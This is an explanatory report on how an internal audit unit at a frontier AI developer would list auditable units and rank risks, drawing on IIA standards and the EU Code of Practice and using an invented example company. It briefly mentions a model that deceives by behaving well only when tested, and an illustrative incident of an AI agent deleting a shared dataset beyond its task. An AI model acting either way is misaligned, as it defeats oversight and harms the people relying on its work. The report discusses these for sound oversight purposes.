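# What an internal audit unit at a frontier AI developer would audit, and in what order

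## What internal audit does, and what a frontier AI developer does that can be audited

An internal audit unit checks whether its organisation keeps its risks under control, and reports its findings to the board of directors. Its members work for the organisation but stay independent of the managers they examine. Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025). Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been slower to adopt it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found no public sign that any of them had such a unit.

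An internal audit unit at a frontier AI developer would have only a few people and many things to audit: tests for dangerous capabilities, computer security, release decisions, suppliers, accounts, and legal duties. What it should audit first depends on what internal auditors can do and where in the developer's work things can go wrong.

### The three lines

Most listed companies divide the work of managing risk according to the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The model (IIA, 2020) updates the older "Three Lines of Defense".

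The first line is the people who make and deliver the product. At an AI developer, these are the researchers who train models and the engineers and product managers who release them, and they are responsible for managing the risks. The second line supports and monitors the first. It includes the compliance and risk staff and whoever maintains the safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Internal audit is the third line.

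A risk office can be part of management even if it criticises a product team severely. According to the IIA, such offices are never fully independent, whoever they report to, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. Internal auditors take no part in those decisions. They answer to the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive, and they have a right of access to the people, records and data they need for their work. They do not give assurance on anything they run or recently ran.

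Directors need this help because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far it can trust that report.

### Risks, controls and criteria

A restaurant that stores raw chicken risks poisoning its customers. It can reduce that risk with controls, which are steps or mechanisms meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. A thermostat keeps the fridge cold, an alarm sounds if it warms up, and the cooks throw away any food that got warm. The inherent risk is the risk before counting any controls. The residual risk is what remains with them in place, such as the chance that the power fails at night, when nobody is there to hear the alarm.

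Audit criteria are the specific standards against which an auditor compares the facts. If a restaurant requires a cook to write down the fridge temperature twice a day, a thirty-day month should produce 60 entries. An auditor who counts 49 has a finding, which is a gap between the criterion and the facts. It is a finding even if the fridge stayed cold all month and nobody fell ill.

The restaurant's alarm is a poorly designed control because it rings in an empty building, while the temperature log is a sensible control that the cooks do not carry out. Auditors look for both kinds of fault. They usually examine the design first, since there is little point in testing how consistently people follow a control that could not work.

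### How an engagement runs

Auditors call a single audit an engagement. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which auditors have had to follow since January 9, 2025, set out its steps. To illustrate them, this report uses an invented company, "the example developer", with invented numbers.

The example developer lets its staff use new models before release. Its policy requires a safety lead to approve each person's access beforehand. The auditors set the objective of establishing whether this approval works, and they set the scope as all access the company granted from January to June. They tell the managers concerned. They then assess the risks in the activity, including fraud, which the Standards require them to consider every time, and choose their criteria. The policy is the obvious criterion, but they must first judge whether it is adequate. If it contains no rule on when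 access ends, they work out a suitable criterion with senior management or the board.

The auditors then write a work program that lists the tests, the methods and the auditor responsible for each. The chief audit executive approves it before testing starts. The auditors take the list of users directly from the access system, because evidence they obtain themselves is more reliable than a list the team gives them. They find that 31 of 200 grants of access have no approval on record.

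With the managers' help, the auditors look for the root cause and learn that every request goes to one person, who was away for five weeks. They rank the finding by how likely harm is and how bad it could be. Their report gives the findings, an overall conclusion on the control, and, for each problem, the person who will fix it and a target date. If managers disagree, the report can include their position, but the auditors need not change a result without a valid reason. If the managers had withheld the access records and refused to give way, the chief audit executive would have taken the matter to the board.

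The repair is management's job. The auditors come back later to confirm that a second approver exists and is approving requests.

### Outside audits and model evaluations

"Internal audit" can also mean, more loosely, any audit that a company carries out on itself, and writers on AI often use it that way. Schuett uses the narrower sense of a standing unit that reports to the board, which excludes a research team reviewing its own model.

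An outside auditor belongs to another organisation, such as the accounting firm that checks a company's financial statements against accounting rules. Executives have less influence over outside auditors than over their own staff, which is why Schuett regards outside auditors as a necessary complement to internal audit. Internal auditors have better access, and can follow a problem from one department to the next and return the following month.

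Evaluators give a model tasks and measure what it can do or tends to do. The research organisation METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular measures skill at cyberattacks. An internal auditor would examine the company rather than the model, checking whether staff ran the evaluations the company had promised, whether they ran them on the version it released, and whether the results reached the people who made the release decision.

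At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that assurance at frontier developers consisted largely of such evaluations and security certificates like ISO and SOC 2. They saw little evidence that it covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, and the use of powerful models inside the company before release received little outside scrutiny. Companies do not have to publish their internal reviews, so they may do some of this work without disclosing it. An internal audit unit would have the best access to these areas.

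### The life of a model, and where controls act

A developer starts work on a frontier model by gathering data, including text, code and images, and buying more from suppliers. The controls at this stage are checks on where the material came from and whether the company may use it, and filters that remove dangerous or unlawful content. Mistakes in the data are hard to undo once training has begun.

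Training is a very large computation that adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the company needs controls against theft from the moment the weights exist and for as long as it wants to keep the model to itself. These controls include access limits, access logs, and secure computing facilities. Further training shapes how the model behaves, such as teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons. This is also a control, but refusals don't protect against a thief who has the weights.

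Developers evaluate a model both during and after training. As a control, staff compare the test results with the capability thresholds in the safety framework, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Schuett points out that the people who build a model often run the tests themselves during training, although a separate team may test it again before release.

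Frontier AI developers use many of their models internally before releasing them to the public. Staff may misuse these models, outsiders may steal them, and a model acting on its own may cause damage that nobody intended. To reduce these risks, a developer can require approval for access before internal use begins, then restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does during use.

At release, a deployment gate keeps a model from wider use until it meets stated conditions and someone approves it. The gate is a control over a decision, so the evidence for it is minutes, test reports and signatures. Other controls start when the first customer begins using the model. Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, block harmful exchanges. Monitoring detects patterns of abuse, and an incident team deals with what gets through.

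The developer then keeps changing the model by training it further, connecting it to new tools, allowing it more computing time per answer, or rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message). Any of these changes can make earlier test results out of date. The key control here is the process for deciding whether a change is large enough to send the model back through evaluation and the gate.

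Gomez and colleagues sort such controls into three levels. The model level includes dangerous-capability tests and classifiers, the system level includes access limits and monitoring, and the governance level includes release gates and board oversight. They rate model-level audits as the most direct evidence of danger, but also the most expensive and the quickest to become outdated, since new ways of tricking models keep appearing. They rate governance audits as cheaper and valid for longer. These ratings are the judgment of people who know auditing and aren't based on measurements, but the reasoning is plausible because a release committee's powers change less often than the methods for getting around a filter.

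### Schuett's case for an internal audit unit

Safety frameworks contain commitments to pause development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. Schuett argues that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate, perhaps without noticing. They may also comply only on paper. Internal auditors could find out whether either is happening by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading the documents.

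Auditors would also examine evaluations, which Schuett says may mislead for four reasons. Developers may not have tested for a certain capability; laboratory results may not carry over to real use; developers may play down worrying results from their own models; and a model capable of deception might behave well only while it is being tested. Auditors could scrutinise how the company chooses its tests, check how well early results predict later ones, challenge biased interpretations of results and, if they have the technical skill, test for deception themselves. On security, Schuett proposes that auditors monitor compliance with recognised standards for secure software and hire outside specialists to attack the company's defences.

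An internal audit unit would also give the board information that had not passed through the executives first. Schuett cites OpenAI in 2023 as a cautionary example. The board members who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them, though Schuett does not claim that an audit unit would have changed the outcome. Employees could also take serious concerns to the unit, which would be independent of management but still inside the company. This helps when the information itself is dangerous. Schuett concedes that receiving such concerns is not a typical role for internal audit.

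Some of these tasks fit the three lines better than others. An auditor who regularly argues with staff in the meetings where they interpret test results is close to doing second-line work, and would find it hard to assess those meetings impartially later. An auditor could avoid most of this problem by only observing the meetings, or by reviewing a sample of past interpretations.

Schuett's own reservations are that audits slow people down and could delay a release by weeks or months, that executives find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, which is encouraging but is only limited evidence that it would improve controls on a model's dangerous capabilities.

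### The assurance role in the EU Code of Practice

Schuett noted that the EU's AI Act contains no rules on internal audit, but that the code of practice then in preparation might. The finished General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does contain some, in a mild form. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here.

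Under its Commitment 8, signatories allocate responsibility for systemic risk, roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. The roles are those of the Three Lines Model under different names. A board committee oversees the risk, and the executives who run research and products own it. Another executive, who must not also run those businesses, supports and monitors them. The remaining role, "systemic risk assurance", is to tell the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's ways of assessing and reducing these risks are adequate.

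The Code names a head of internal audit as an example of who might hold the assurance role, alongside a chief audit executive and a relevant sub-committee. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports whoever holds the role, with outside assurance as appropriate. A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, including the other three roles, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Signatories may organise things differently, so a company can comply without a unit called internal audit, but it must still define the assurance role. In small and medium-sized companies, the board may carry out periodic assessments itself.

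The Code sets no timetable or order of priority for this role's audits. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations behind the Code, which the Act places on general-purpose models, applied from August 2, 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

### What Standard 9.4 requires of an audit plan

A chief audit executive has to use the profession's own rules, the IIA's Standards, to choose what to audit. Standard 9.4 covers the audit plan, which names the engagements for a coming period. The executive must base the plan on a written assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, repeated at least once a year with input from the board and senior management. The plan must state what staff, money and technology it needs. The executive must also consider covering information technology governance, fraud, the compliance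 and ethics programs, and other high-risk areas. At a frontier developer, those other areas include nearly everything that distinguishes the company from an ordinary software firm.

The board approves the plan and any significant change to it. The chief audit executive has to tell the board and senior management what the auditors lack the resources to cover, where their access to information has been restricted, and why the plan omits an assurance engagement in any high-risk area. If the example developer's auditors put off auditing the security of model weights for another year, they must give their reasons to the board, which can overrule them.

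Standard 9.4 contains no formula for ranking auditable units (the processes, systems or teams that auditors could examine). The non-binding guidance that accompanies it suggests weighing each unit's level of risk against what the auditors know about its controls. It also warns against relying on management's list of risks unless the auditors have concluded that the company's risk management works. At a developer whose risk office is new, the auditors would have to do much of the risk assessment themselves.

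A yearly plan will soon be out of date in a company that changes quickly, and the guidance allows for updates every six months, every quarter or even every month. It recommends reserving a share of hours for urgent requests. The plan should also show which engagements the unit would do next with more staff, so that directors can see what a larger budget would buy.

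## Listing everything that could be audited

Auditors plan their work by ranking the parts of a company by risk, and they can't rank a part that nobody has listed. They therefore often start with an audit universe, the full list of things in an organisation that they could examine, which are called auditable units. The Standards let the chief audit executive decide whether to make one, but regulators in some industries, such as financial services, require it. *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025), the IIA's guide to this work, says there is no single right way to make the list.

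The example developer has 3,000 staff and ten internal auditors. It rents its computing power from cloud suppliers. Each year it releases six major models and logs 600 smaller changes. It is preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange. All figures for this company are illustrative.

### Building the list

The auditors begin by finding out what the company is trying to achieve. They read the strategic plan, the organisation chart, the minutes of the board and its committees, management's risk register, and earlier reports from outside auditors. They interview directors and executives, and then the people who do the work. The IIA also recommends informal conversation, because employees may mention things they would not raise in a formal meeting. For example, an engineer might remark over lunch that the team still runs a model the company retired last year.

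Next, the auditors find out how the company already sorts its activities, risks and controls, and they draft a list of units to audit. Each unit needs a clear objective, an initial scope and an estimate of resources. In *Internal Audit*, ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, compares dividing a company into units to cutting a cake into pieces that an auditor can manage, and calls it subjective. For the example developer, "security" is too big a unit because a dozen managers run parts of it, while the form for requesting access to one computer is too small. As a rule of thumb, one person should answer for the unit, and a few auditors should be able to examine it in a couple of months. If the list is very long, rating every risk in every unit later becomes cumbersome.

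The board and senior management then comment on the draft. The auditors revise the list whenever the company's structure or strategy changes, its technology advances or its performance slips. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. The example developer releases one about every 60 days, so its auditors reread the list after each release.

Professional bodies differ on how closely the list should follow management's own divisions. The IIA favours the structure closest to management's because it makes it easier to coordinate with the risk and compliance staff. *Risk assessments and prioritisation of internal audit work*, from the Chartered IIA, the British institute, quotes a code for financial firms under which internal audit should "form its own judgement" about the divisions. The British advice suits a frontier developer better. Schuett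 found no public sign that these companies had a team responsible for all their risks together. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, dealt only with catastrophic ones. That evidence is a few years old, but where it still holds, auditors who copy management's divisions will leave out the risks that no division covers.

### Four ways to divide a company

Suppose the example developer wants to stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. Researchers train a classifier to recognise dangerous requests. Product engineers send each product's traffic through it, and security staff review what it blocks and close accounts. Then the developer launches a voice service, and the engineers forget to connect it to the classifier.

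Auditors who divide the company by department could miss that a voice service is running without the classifier meant to protect it. All three departments involved would pass, because the auditors would find that research built an accurate classifier, security staff reviewed every alert within a day, and the product department completed its launch checklist, which doesn't mention the classifier. Departments are still a convenient starting point, because each has an obvious owner and auditors can check the list against the organisation chart.

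Dividing the list by process lets auditors follow work across departments. They can trace a customer's request from its arrival to the closing of the account, and by doing this for each product they may find, for example, that voice requests skip a step. This method works less well where there is no regular sequence of steps. Researchers may run an experiment once, on a computing cluster they set up that morning, and never write down a procedure. A list of processes can also miss stored model weights, which need protection even when no process is using them.

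A list divided by risk would have an entry such as "a customer gets help with a biological weapon". That entry would cover the classifier, the connections to it, the closing of accounts, and the theft of weights, since a thief could run the model without the classifier. But the list can contain only risks that somebody has thought of, and Schuett expects some to be missing because many risks from frontier AI are unprecedented. A shared system such as login matters to a dozen risks, so auditors may examine it repeatedly, or each may assume that a colleague has done so.

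In a division by obligation, the auditors list laws, contracts and published promises, each of which comes with its own audit criteria. If the company has promised safeguards on every product, the auditors can list the products and find the voice service. But they will overlook activities that no rule clearly covers, such as the company's internal use of models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of such use, concludes that some existing laws could already cover it, but only under certain interpretations. Whether the auditors list an activity that could cause great harm would then depend on how a lawyer interprets those laws.

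According to ICAS, most audit universes combine several of these methods. The example developer's auditors list mostly processes, plus a few systems and legal entities, and record obligations in a separate column. They treat misuse safeguards as one unit with one owner, although three departments run them. Gomez and colleagues see a similar benefit in audits that examine the model, the surrounding systems and the governance together, since these can expose a mismatch between the technical risk and the company's oversight of it. They also rate such audits among the most expensive.

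### The example developer's universe

The table shows the 24 units the auditors settled on. All its entries are illustrative. The company has signed the EU Code of Practice and holds a security certificate that an outside firm renews each year.

| Auditable unit | Owner | Objective | Source of obligation | Who already checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of risk | Company secretary | Directors get accurate, timely reports on risk | Company law; EU Code | Nobody |
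| Safety framework compliance | Head of safety | The company does what its framework promises | Safety framework; EU Code | Risk office |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Head of evaluations | Tests find dangerous abilities before release | Safety framework; EU Code | Outside evaluators, for major releases |
| Misuse safeguards | Head of safeguards | Every product blocks and detects dangerous requests | Safety framework | Outside testers, for the classifier only |
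| Model weight security | Chief security officer | Nobody copies weights without permission | Safety framework | Outside specialists who try to break in |
| Release decisions | Chief product officer | No major model goes out before it meets the conditions | Safety framework; EU Code | Risk office |
| Changes to released models | Head of product engineering | Significant changes go back through testing | Safety framework; change policy | Nobody |
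| Models in internal use | Head of research | Staff use unreleased models only as approved | Access policy | Nobody |
| Permissions of AI agents | Head of IT | Each agent can reach only what its task needs | Access policy | Nobody |
| Research computing clusters | Head of research computing | Only approved people and jobs use them | Security policy | Security team |
| Staff and contractor accounts | Head of IT | People lose access when they leave or change jobs | Security policy; customer contracts | Certificate auditor |
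| Incidents and near misses | Head of incident response | Staff report failures, contain them and fix the causes | Safety framework; law; contracts | Risk office |
| Staff concerns | General counsel | Employees can report wrongdoing safely | Employment law; conduct policy | Nobody |
| Training data | Head of data | The company uses data lawfully and filters out dangerous material | Copyright and privacy law | Legal team |
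| Data and annotation suppliers | Head of data | Firms that supply or label data meet agreed standards | Contracts; labour law | Purchasing team |
| Cloud suppliers | Head of infrastructure | Suppliers deliver the capacity and security they promised | Contracts | Suppliers' own auditors |
| Customer data | Privacy officer | The company keeps and uses customer data lawfully | Privacy law; contracts | Certificate auditor; large customers |
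| Trade restrictions | General counsel | The company does not serve banned customers | Trade law | Compliance team |
| Service recovery | Head of infrastructure | Products return quickly after a breakdown | Customer contracts | Certificate auditor |
| Financial reporting | Chief financial officer | The accounts are complete and correct | Accounting and company law | Outside accountants |
| Sales and billing | Chief financial officer | Customers pay for what they used | Contracts; accounting rules | Outside accountants |
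| Purchasing, pay and expenses | Chief financial officer | Money goes only to genuine suppliers and staff | Tax and employment law; spending policy | Outside accountants |
| Share listing | Chief financial officer | Statements to investors are true and complete | Securities law | Outside accountants and lawyers |
| Acquired companies | Head of corporate development | New subsidiaries adopt the company's controls | Purchase agreements; company policies | Nobody |

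Fraud has no row of its own, because it could occur in sales, purchasing or the reporting of test results. The IIA points out that fraud, ethics and technology risks can belong to several units. The auditors mark the units where fraud is most plausible.

### The assurance map

The last column of the table begins an assurance map, which shows who already checks each unit, how independently and how recently. The map shows gaps, where nobody checks, and duplication, where several people check the same thing. Nobody checks six of the example developer's 24 units. Outside accountants look at all four finance units.

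Even when the column names a checker, part of the area may be unchecked, so the auditors also record what each checker examined. For model weights, outside specialists independent of management did their work in February. Their report covers the office network but not the research clusters, where several teams keep copies of the weights. In the customer data row, the checks overlap. In one year, the certificate auditor and two large customers all asked the same engineers for the same access logs.

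According to Schuett, when such work is uncoordinated, the board tires of overlapping reports that still leave gaps in coverage. Standard 9.5 therefore requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other checkers and to consider relying on their work. The IIA's *Coordination and Reliance* describes a way to decide how much reliance is reasonable. The example developer's auditors could probably rely on the outside accountants for much of the billing work. They should be more careful with the risk office's view of release decisions, because that office advises the executives who make them. Even when the auditors rely on others' work, the chief audit executive remains responsible for the conclusion and should periodically reconsider the arrangement.

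Many companies find this coordination hard, often because they have not separated the three lines properly. A frontier developer could easily have the same problem. If one team designs the dangerous-capability tests, runs them and advises on the release, the auditors cannot count its advice as an independent check on its tests.

The auditors still have to score how much harm a failure in a unit could do, so an empty cell alone does not put that unit at the top of the plan.

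### Two tests of completeness

The auditors first try to trace every published commitment to a unit. They collect the safety framework, the reports published with each model, the privacy notice, standard customer contracts and old blog posts. They add pledges the company has made with others, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They split these texts into single promises, because one sentence may contain two or three.

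At the example developer, this produces 160 promises (an illustrative figure), and 151 of them fit a unit. One of the other nine, made in a two-year-old blog post, is to give outside researchers early access to each major model. The employee who arranged this access has left, and nobody took over. The auditors add the promise to the scope of dangerous-capability evaluations and ask the head of evaluations to accept responsibility for it. They also look for promises that fit two units, since each unit's owner may think the other is keeping them.

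The second test does the same with past incidents. The auditors gather an illustrative 90 incidents and near misses from the incident log, help-desk tickets, legal claims and refunds. In one case, an AI agent working through an engineer's account deleted a shared dataset, and the help desk recorded it as the engineer's mistake. No unit in the first draft covered this incident, so the auditors added a row to the table for the permissions of AI agents.

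The first test cannot find a danger that the company has never made a promise about. The second depends on people reporting what went wrong, so a company with poor reporting will pass it easily. Adding incidents from other developers helps with both problems.

### Units that are easily left out

According to the IIA, some organisations check their audit universe for omissions by comparing it with an extract from the human resources system. This works well for finding forgotten teams. But much of what matters at an AI developer does not appear there, so the auditors also need the list of accounts from the login system, cloud bills, and the register of the company's legal entities.

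Models that only staff can use don't appear in a list of products. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, companies sometimes use models internally for a long time before release, and they may have strong reasons to keep their best future models entirely to themselves, such as using them to research the next generation of AI. The paper describes it as plausible that internal models get less oversight and fewer safeguards than public ones. It infers this from companies' incentives and doesn't count actual safeguards, but an auditor can test the claim by comparing the controls on the same model before and after release. In the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries, by comparison, strict rules govern how companies handle dangerous products whether or not they sell them.

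Research clusters are easy to overlook because researchers can rent them and give them up quickly. The example developer's cloud bill lists 14 clusters, while the security team's inventory lists 11 (illustrative figures). A research group opened the other three under an old project code to meet a deadline, and one of them holds a copy of an unreleased model's weights.

An acquired firm comes with its own cloud accounts, suppliers and habits. Lawyers and accountants examine it closely before the purchase, but not afterwards. If the example developer buys a 40-person start-up, the start-up's staff may keep their old login system for a year while also gaining access to the developer's models. An audit of the developer's own login system would not detect a former start-up employee whose account on the old system still works.

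AI agents may have much the same permissions as staff. They can read documents, change code or approve payments, often through an account in an employee's name, so their actions appear in the access log as the employee's. Human resources has no record of them. To find these agents, auditors can look for accounts that are active all night or perform hundreds of actions a minute, and can ask each team which agents it runs.

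### Where the IIA's guidance fits an AI developer

The IIA also publishes guidance specifically for AI, the Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework, which it released in 2017 and updated in 2024. The IIA (2024) presents it as practical help for auditors at any level of experience, with a checklist to get them started. Its three parts cover governance by the board, management by the first and second lines, and the work of internal audit.

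The Portuguese edition, *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), suggests that auditors start by asking how the organisation uses AI. If nobody knows, they go to the IT department first, then to other departments, and help management make an inventory. The inventory records each AI tool's purpose and risks, and who uses, manages and oversees it.

This is good advice for a company that buys AI, such as a bank with a chatbot. It's also useful to the example developer as a user of AI, because an inventory by department would turn up the agent that approves refunds in finance. It is much less useful for the models the company builds. The guidance on suppliers is written for companies whose AI was made by another firm, so auditors should get a report on that firm's controls and a contractual right to audit it. But the example developer is the supplier, and its customers ask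 it for the report. The framework also proposes that internal auditors advise on AI projects as members of a company's AI leadership team, with protections for their independence, but at a company whose whole business is AI, that team would be nearly the same as the executive committee.

According to the framework, auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance about AI, because it is complex and changes quickly. Limited assurance means roughly that the auditors found no sign of a problem, which is weaker than a positive conclusion that the controls work. The IIA's own summary refers to "reasonable assurance", the stronger kind. A chief audit executive should tell the board which kind each report offers. Auditors can realistically reach a positive conclusion about how staff access is approved, but even limited assurance may be too much to offer for the claim that a model has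 no undiscovered dangerous ability.

The general guide to audit plans has a different weakness, which is that the IIA describes most kinds of risk there as potential losses to the business. If a stranger used a stolen model to attack a hospital, most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. The example developer's auditors therefore treat public safety as a company objective, alongside revenue and growth, so that a threat to it counts as a risk even when the company would lose little.

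### Topical Requirements

The IIA's Topical Requirements are mandatory, unlike its guides. Each sets a minimum for how auditors assess governance, risk management and controls in one area of risk, and takes effect 12 months after the IIA issues it. According to *What are Topical Requirements?*, they apply when the topic is the subject of an assurance engagement in the plan, when auditors come across it during another engagement, and when someone requests an engagement on it later. If the auditors leave out part of a requirement, they must record why. They may use another recognised framework if they can show that it covers the same material.

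These requirements "do not mandate internal audit functions to examine a specific topic", as the IIA explained when it announced the first of them in *The Institute of Internal Auditors Releases the Cybersecurity Topical Requirement*. The risk assessment still determines what goes into the plan. But a topic can also come up unexpectedly during an audit. The IIA (2025) gives the example of auditors who are checking payments to suppliers and discover a cyber risk in the web page for purchase orders. They must then apply the cybersecurity requirement, though they may limit it to the relevant controls.

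Two requirements are in force as of early December 2026. The *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) took effect on February 5, 2026, and the *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025) on September 15. The *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), on how people act and make decisions at work, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement* (2026), on preparing for disruption and recovering from it, follows on April 30, 2027. The IIA has also published a consultation draft of an *Anti-Corruption Topical Requirement* (2026), and its *IPPF Updates* (2026) shows plans to consult on talent management and fraud risk.

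For the example developer, the cybersecurity requirement applies to model weights, research clusters, staff accounts and the permissions of AI agents. The third-party requirement applies to cloud, data and annotation suppliers. The behavior requirement will matter for staff concerns and release decisions, where pressure to meet a launch date can affect what people are willing to report. None of the four deals specifically with whether a model is dangerous or whether the tests for that are any good. For units that cover those questions, the auditors have to take their criteria mainly from the company's own safety framework and the EU Code.

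## Ranking rare catastrophic risks against routine compliance risks

The example developer's 24 units still have to be ranked. One of them is model weight security, where a failure may never happen but could be a disaster. Another includes expenses, where somebody cheats every couple of years and the company loses little. The developer's ten auditors can't examine every unit every year, so they need a way to compare risks as different as these. Auditors usually give each unit a score, which works tolerably for ordinary business risks but badly for rare disasters. As before, all the developer's figures are illustrative.

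### How auditors usually score risk

The IIA's guide to audit plans offers two methods: scoring the specific risks within each unit, or scoring every unit on the same set of factors. The example developer's auditors combine them. They rate the likelihood and impact of a failure from 1 to 5, multiply the ratings, and then adjust the result for the strength of the controls, recent change, and the time since the last audit.

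Theft of the weights is very unlikely in any one year but would be extremely harmful, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. Expense fraud is likely but does little harm, so it scores 4 × 2 = 8.

For weight security, the auditors multiply the score by 0.8 because managers rate the controls as strong, by 1.5 because the company has opened new research clusters, and by 1.3 because internal audit has never examined the unit. This brings the score to 7.8. Expense controls are average and have not changed, but the last audit was two years ago, so the auditors multiply that score by 1.1 and get 8.8, which still ranks expenses first.

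The discount for strong controls is questionable because it relies on the word of the people who run them. If the controls are weaker than managers believe, the area they protect is riskier than it looks and less likely to be audited. The auditors could withhold the discount until someone independent has tested the controls. Weight security would then score 9.75 and move ahead of expenses, so the order of the plan depends on a multiplier that was chosen for convenience.

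### Why the score fails for rare disasters

The expected loss from a risk is the chance that it happens in a year multiplied by the harm it would do. If weight theft has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, counting harm to the public as well as the company, its expected loss is $100 million a year. A 50% chance of losing $1 million to expense fraud has an expected loss of $0.5 million. The basic score ranks expenses above theft by 8 to 5, although the expected loss from theft is 200 times larger.

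The error arises because ratings from 1 to 5 show only the order of the levels, not how far apart they are. An impact of 5 looks two and a half times as bad as an impact of 2, but here the loss is 10,000 times as large. Multiplying the ratings cannot correct this, since the highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest.

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. If the top impact rating starts at $100 million, a $150 million lawsuit gets the same rating as a $10 billion theft. If the lowest likelihood rating covers everything below 5% a year, risks with annual likelihoods of 4% and 0.01% get the same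 rating.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks two fuel-leak hazards. According to Cox, matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more harmful events are rarer.

For example, suppose a matrix divides likelihood into high and low at 50%, and loss at $50 million. It rates a risk as medium if one of the two is high and as low if neither is. A 65% chance of losing $10 million gets a medium rating, with an expected loss of $6.5 million. A 40% chance of losing $35 million gets a low rating, but its expected loss is $14 million. If each extra $1 million of loss goes with one percentage point less likelihood, as it does between these two, every risk rated low has a larger expected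 loss than every risk rated medium, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

Most companies' risks probably have this negative correlation, since a company with frequent disasters would not last long. Cox shows that a matrix can mislead but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, and notes that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions. Managers nevertheless tend to assume that a matrix's colours rank risks by size, as the blog Eight to Late points out in *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009).

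*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends replacing qualitative rankings with simple models that use real quantities, then having managers review the models. An audit unit can fit such a model on one page.

### What an hour of audit buys

The largest risk is not always the best one to audit, because the auditors may be unable to do much about it. They need to estimate how much an hour of their work would reduce the expected loss:

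Value per hour = chance the control is defective × chance the audit gets it fixed × yearly loss avoided ÷ hours

| Illustrative estimate | Weight theft | Expense fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the control is defective | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance the audit gets it fixed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Yearly loss avoided by fixing it | $20 million | $0.25 million |
| Hours of audit work | 800 | 200 |
| Value per hour | $2,250 | $300 |

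Repairing the defect in weight security would avoid only a fifth of the expected loss from weight theft, because thieves could look for another way in. Repairing the expense control would halve the expected loss from fraud. The weight audit would also take longer and be less likely to succeed. The expected loss from weight theft is 200 times that from fraud, and even with these disadvantages, an hour spent on the weight audit would still avoid seven and a half times as much expected loss as an hour spent on the expense audit.

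If the other estimates stay the same, the value of an hour on weight security is proportional to the yearly chance of theft. It falls to $300 when that chance is about 0.13%, or once in 750 years, and the order reverses only below that point.

The formula leaves out some benefits of an audit. Staff may take more care if they expect one, and directors can use a report confirming that a control works. The formula also treats each audit separately. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list may not reduce risk the most when the benefits of different activities are correlated.

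Overlap between audits causes a similar problem. Suppose the example developer has time for two of three audits of equal length. On its own, an audit of weight security is worth $1.8 million, one of research clusters $1.6 million, and one of incident handling $0.6 million. If the cluster audit would mostly find the same defects as the weight audit, it might add only $0.2 million. The top two audits would then be worth $2.0 million together, while the weight and incident audits would be worth $2.4 million. The auditors should therefore recalculate the values of the remaining audits after choosing each one.

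### Are the probabilities invented?

The 1% is a guess, because there is no long record of weight thefts from which to calculate a yearly rate. Giving the likelihood a rating of 1 is also a guess, and a vaguer one. The auditors only need to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.13% to settle the order. If the security staff's estimates range from 0.5% to 5%, the value of an hour ranges from $1,125 to $11,250, and weight security stays first throughout.

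The order is less reliable if several estimates are too high at once. With a 0.4% chance of theft and a 10% chance that the audit gets the defect fixed, an hour spent auditing weight security is worth exactly $300. Neither change looks extreme, so the auditors should test the order by changing several estimates together as well as one at a time.

They can also break the guess into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. It starts with attackers who use little or no AI, then estimates how much AI would change each number, using models' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks as evidence. It then runs many random simulations to combine the estimates into a range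 of yearly damage.

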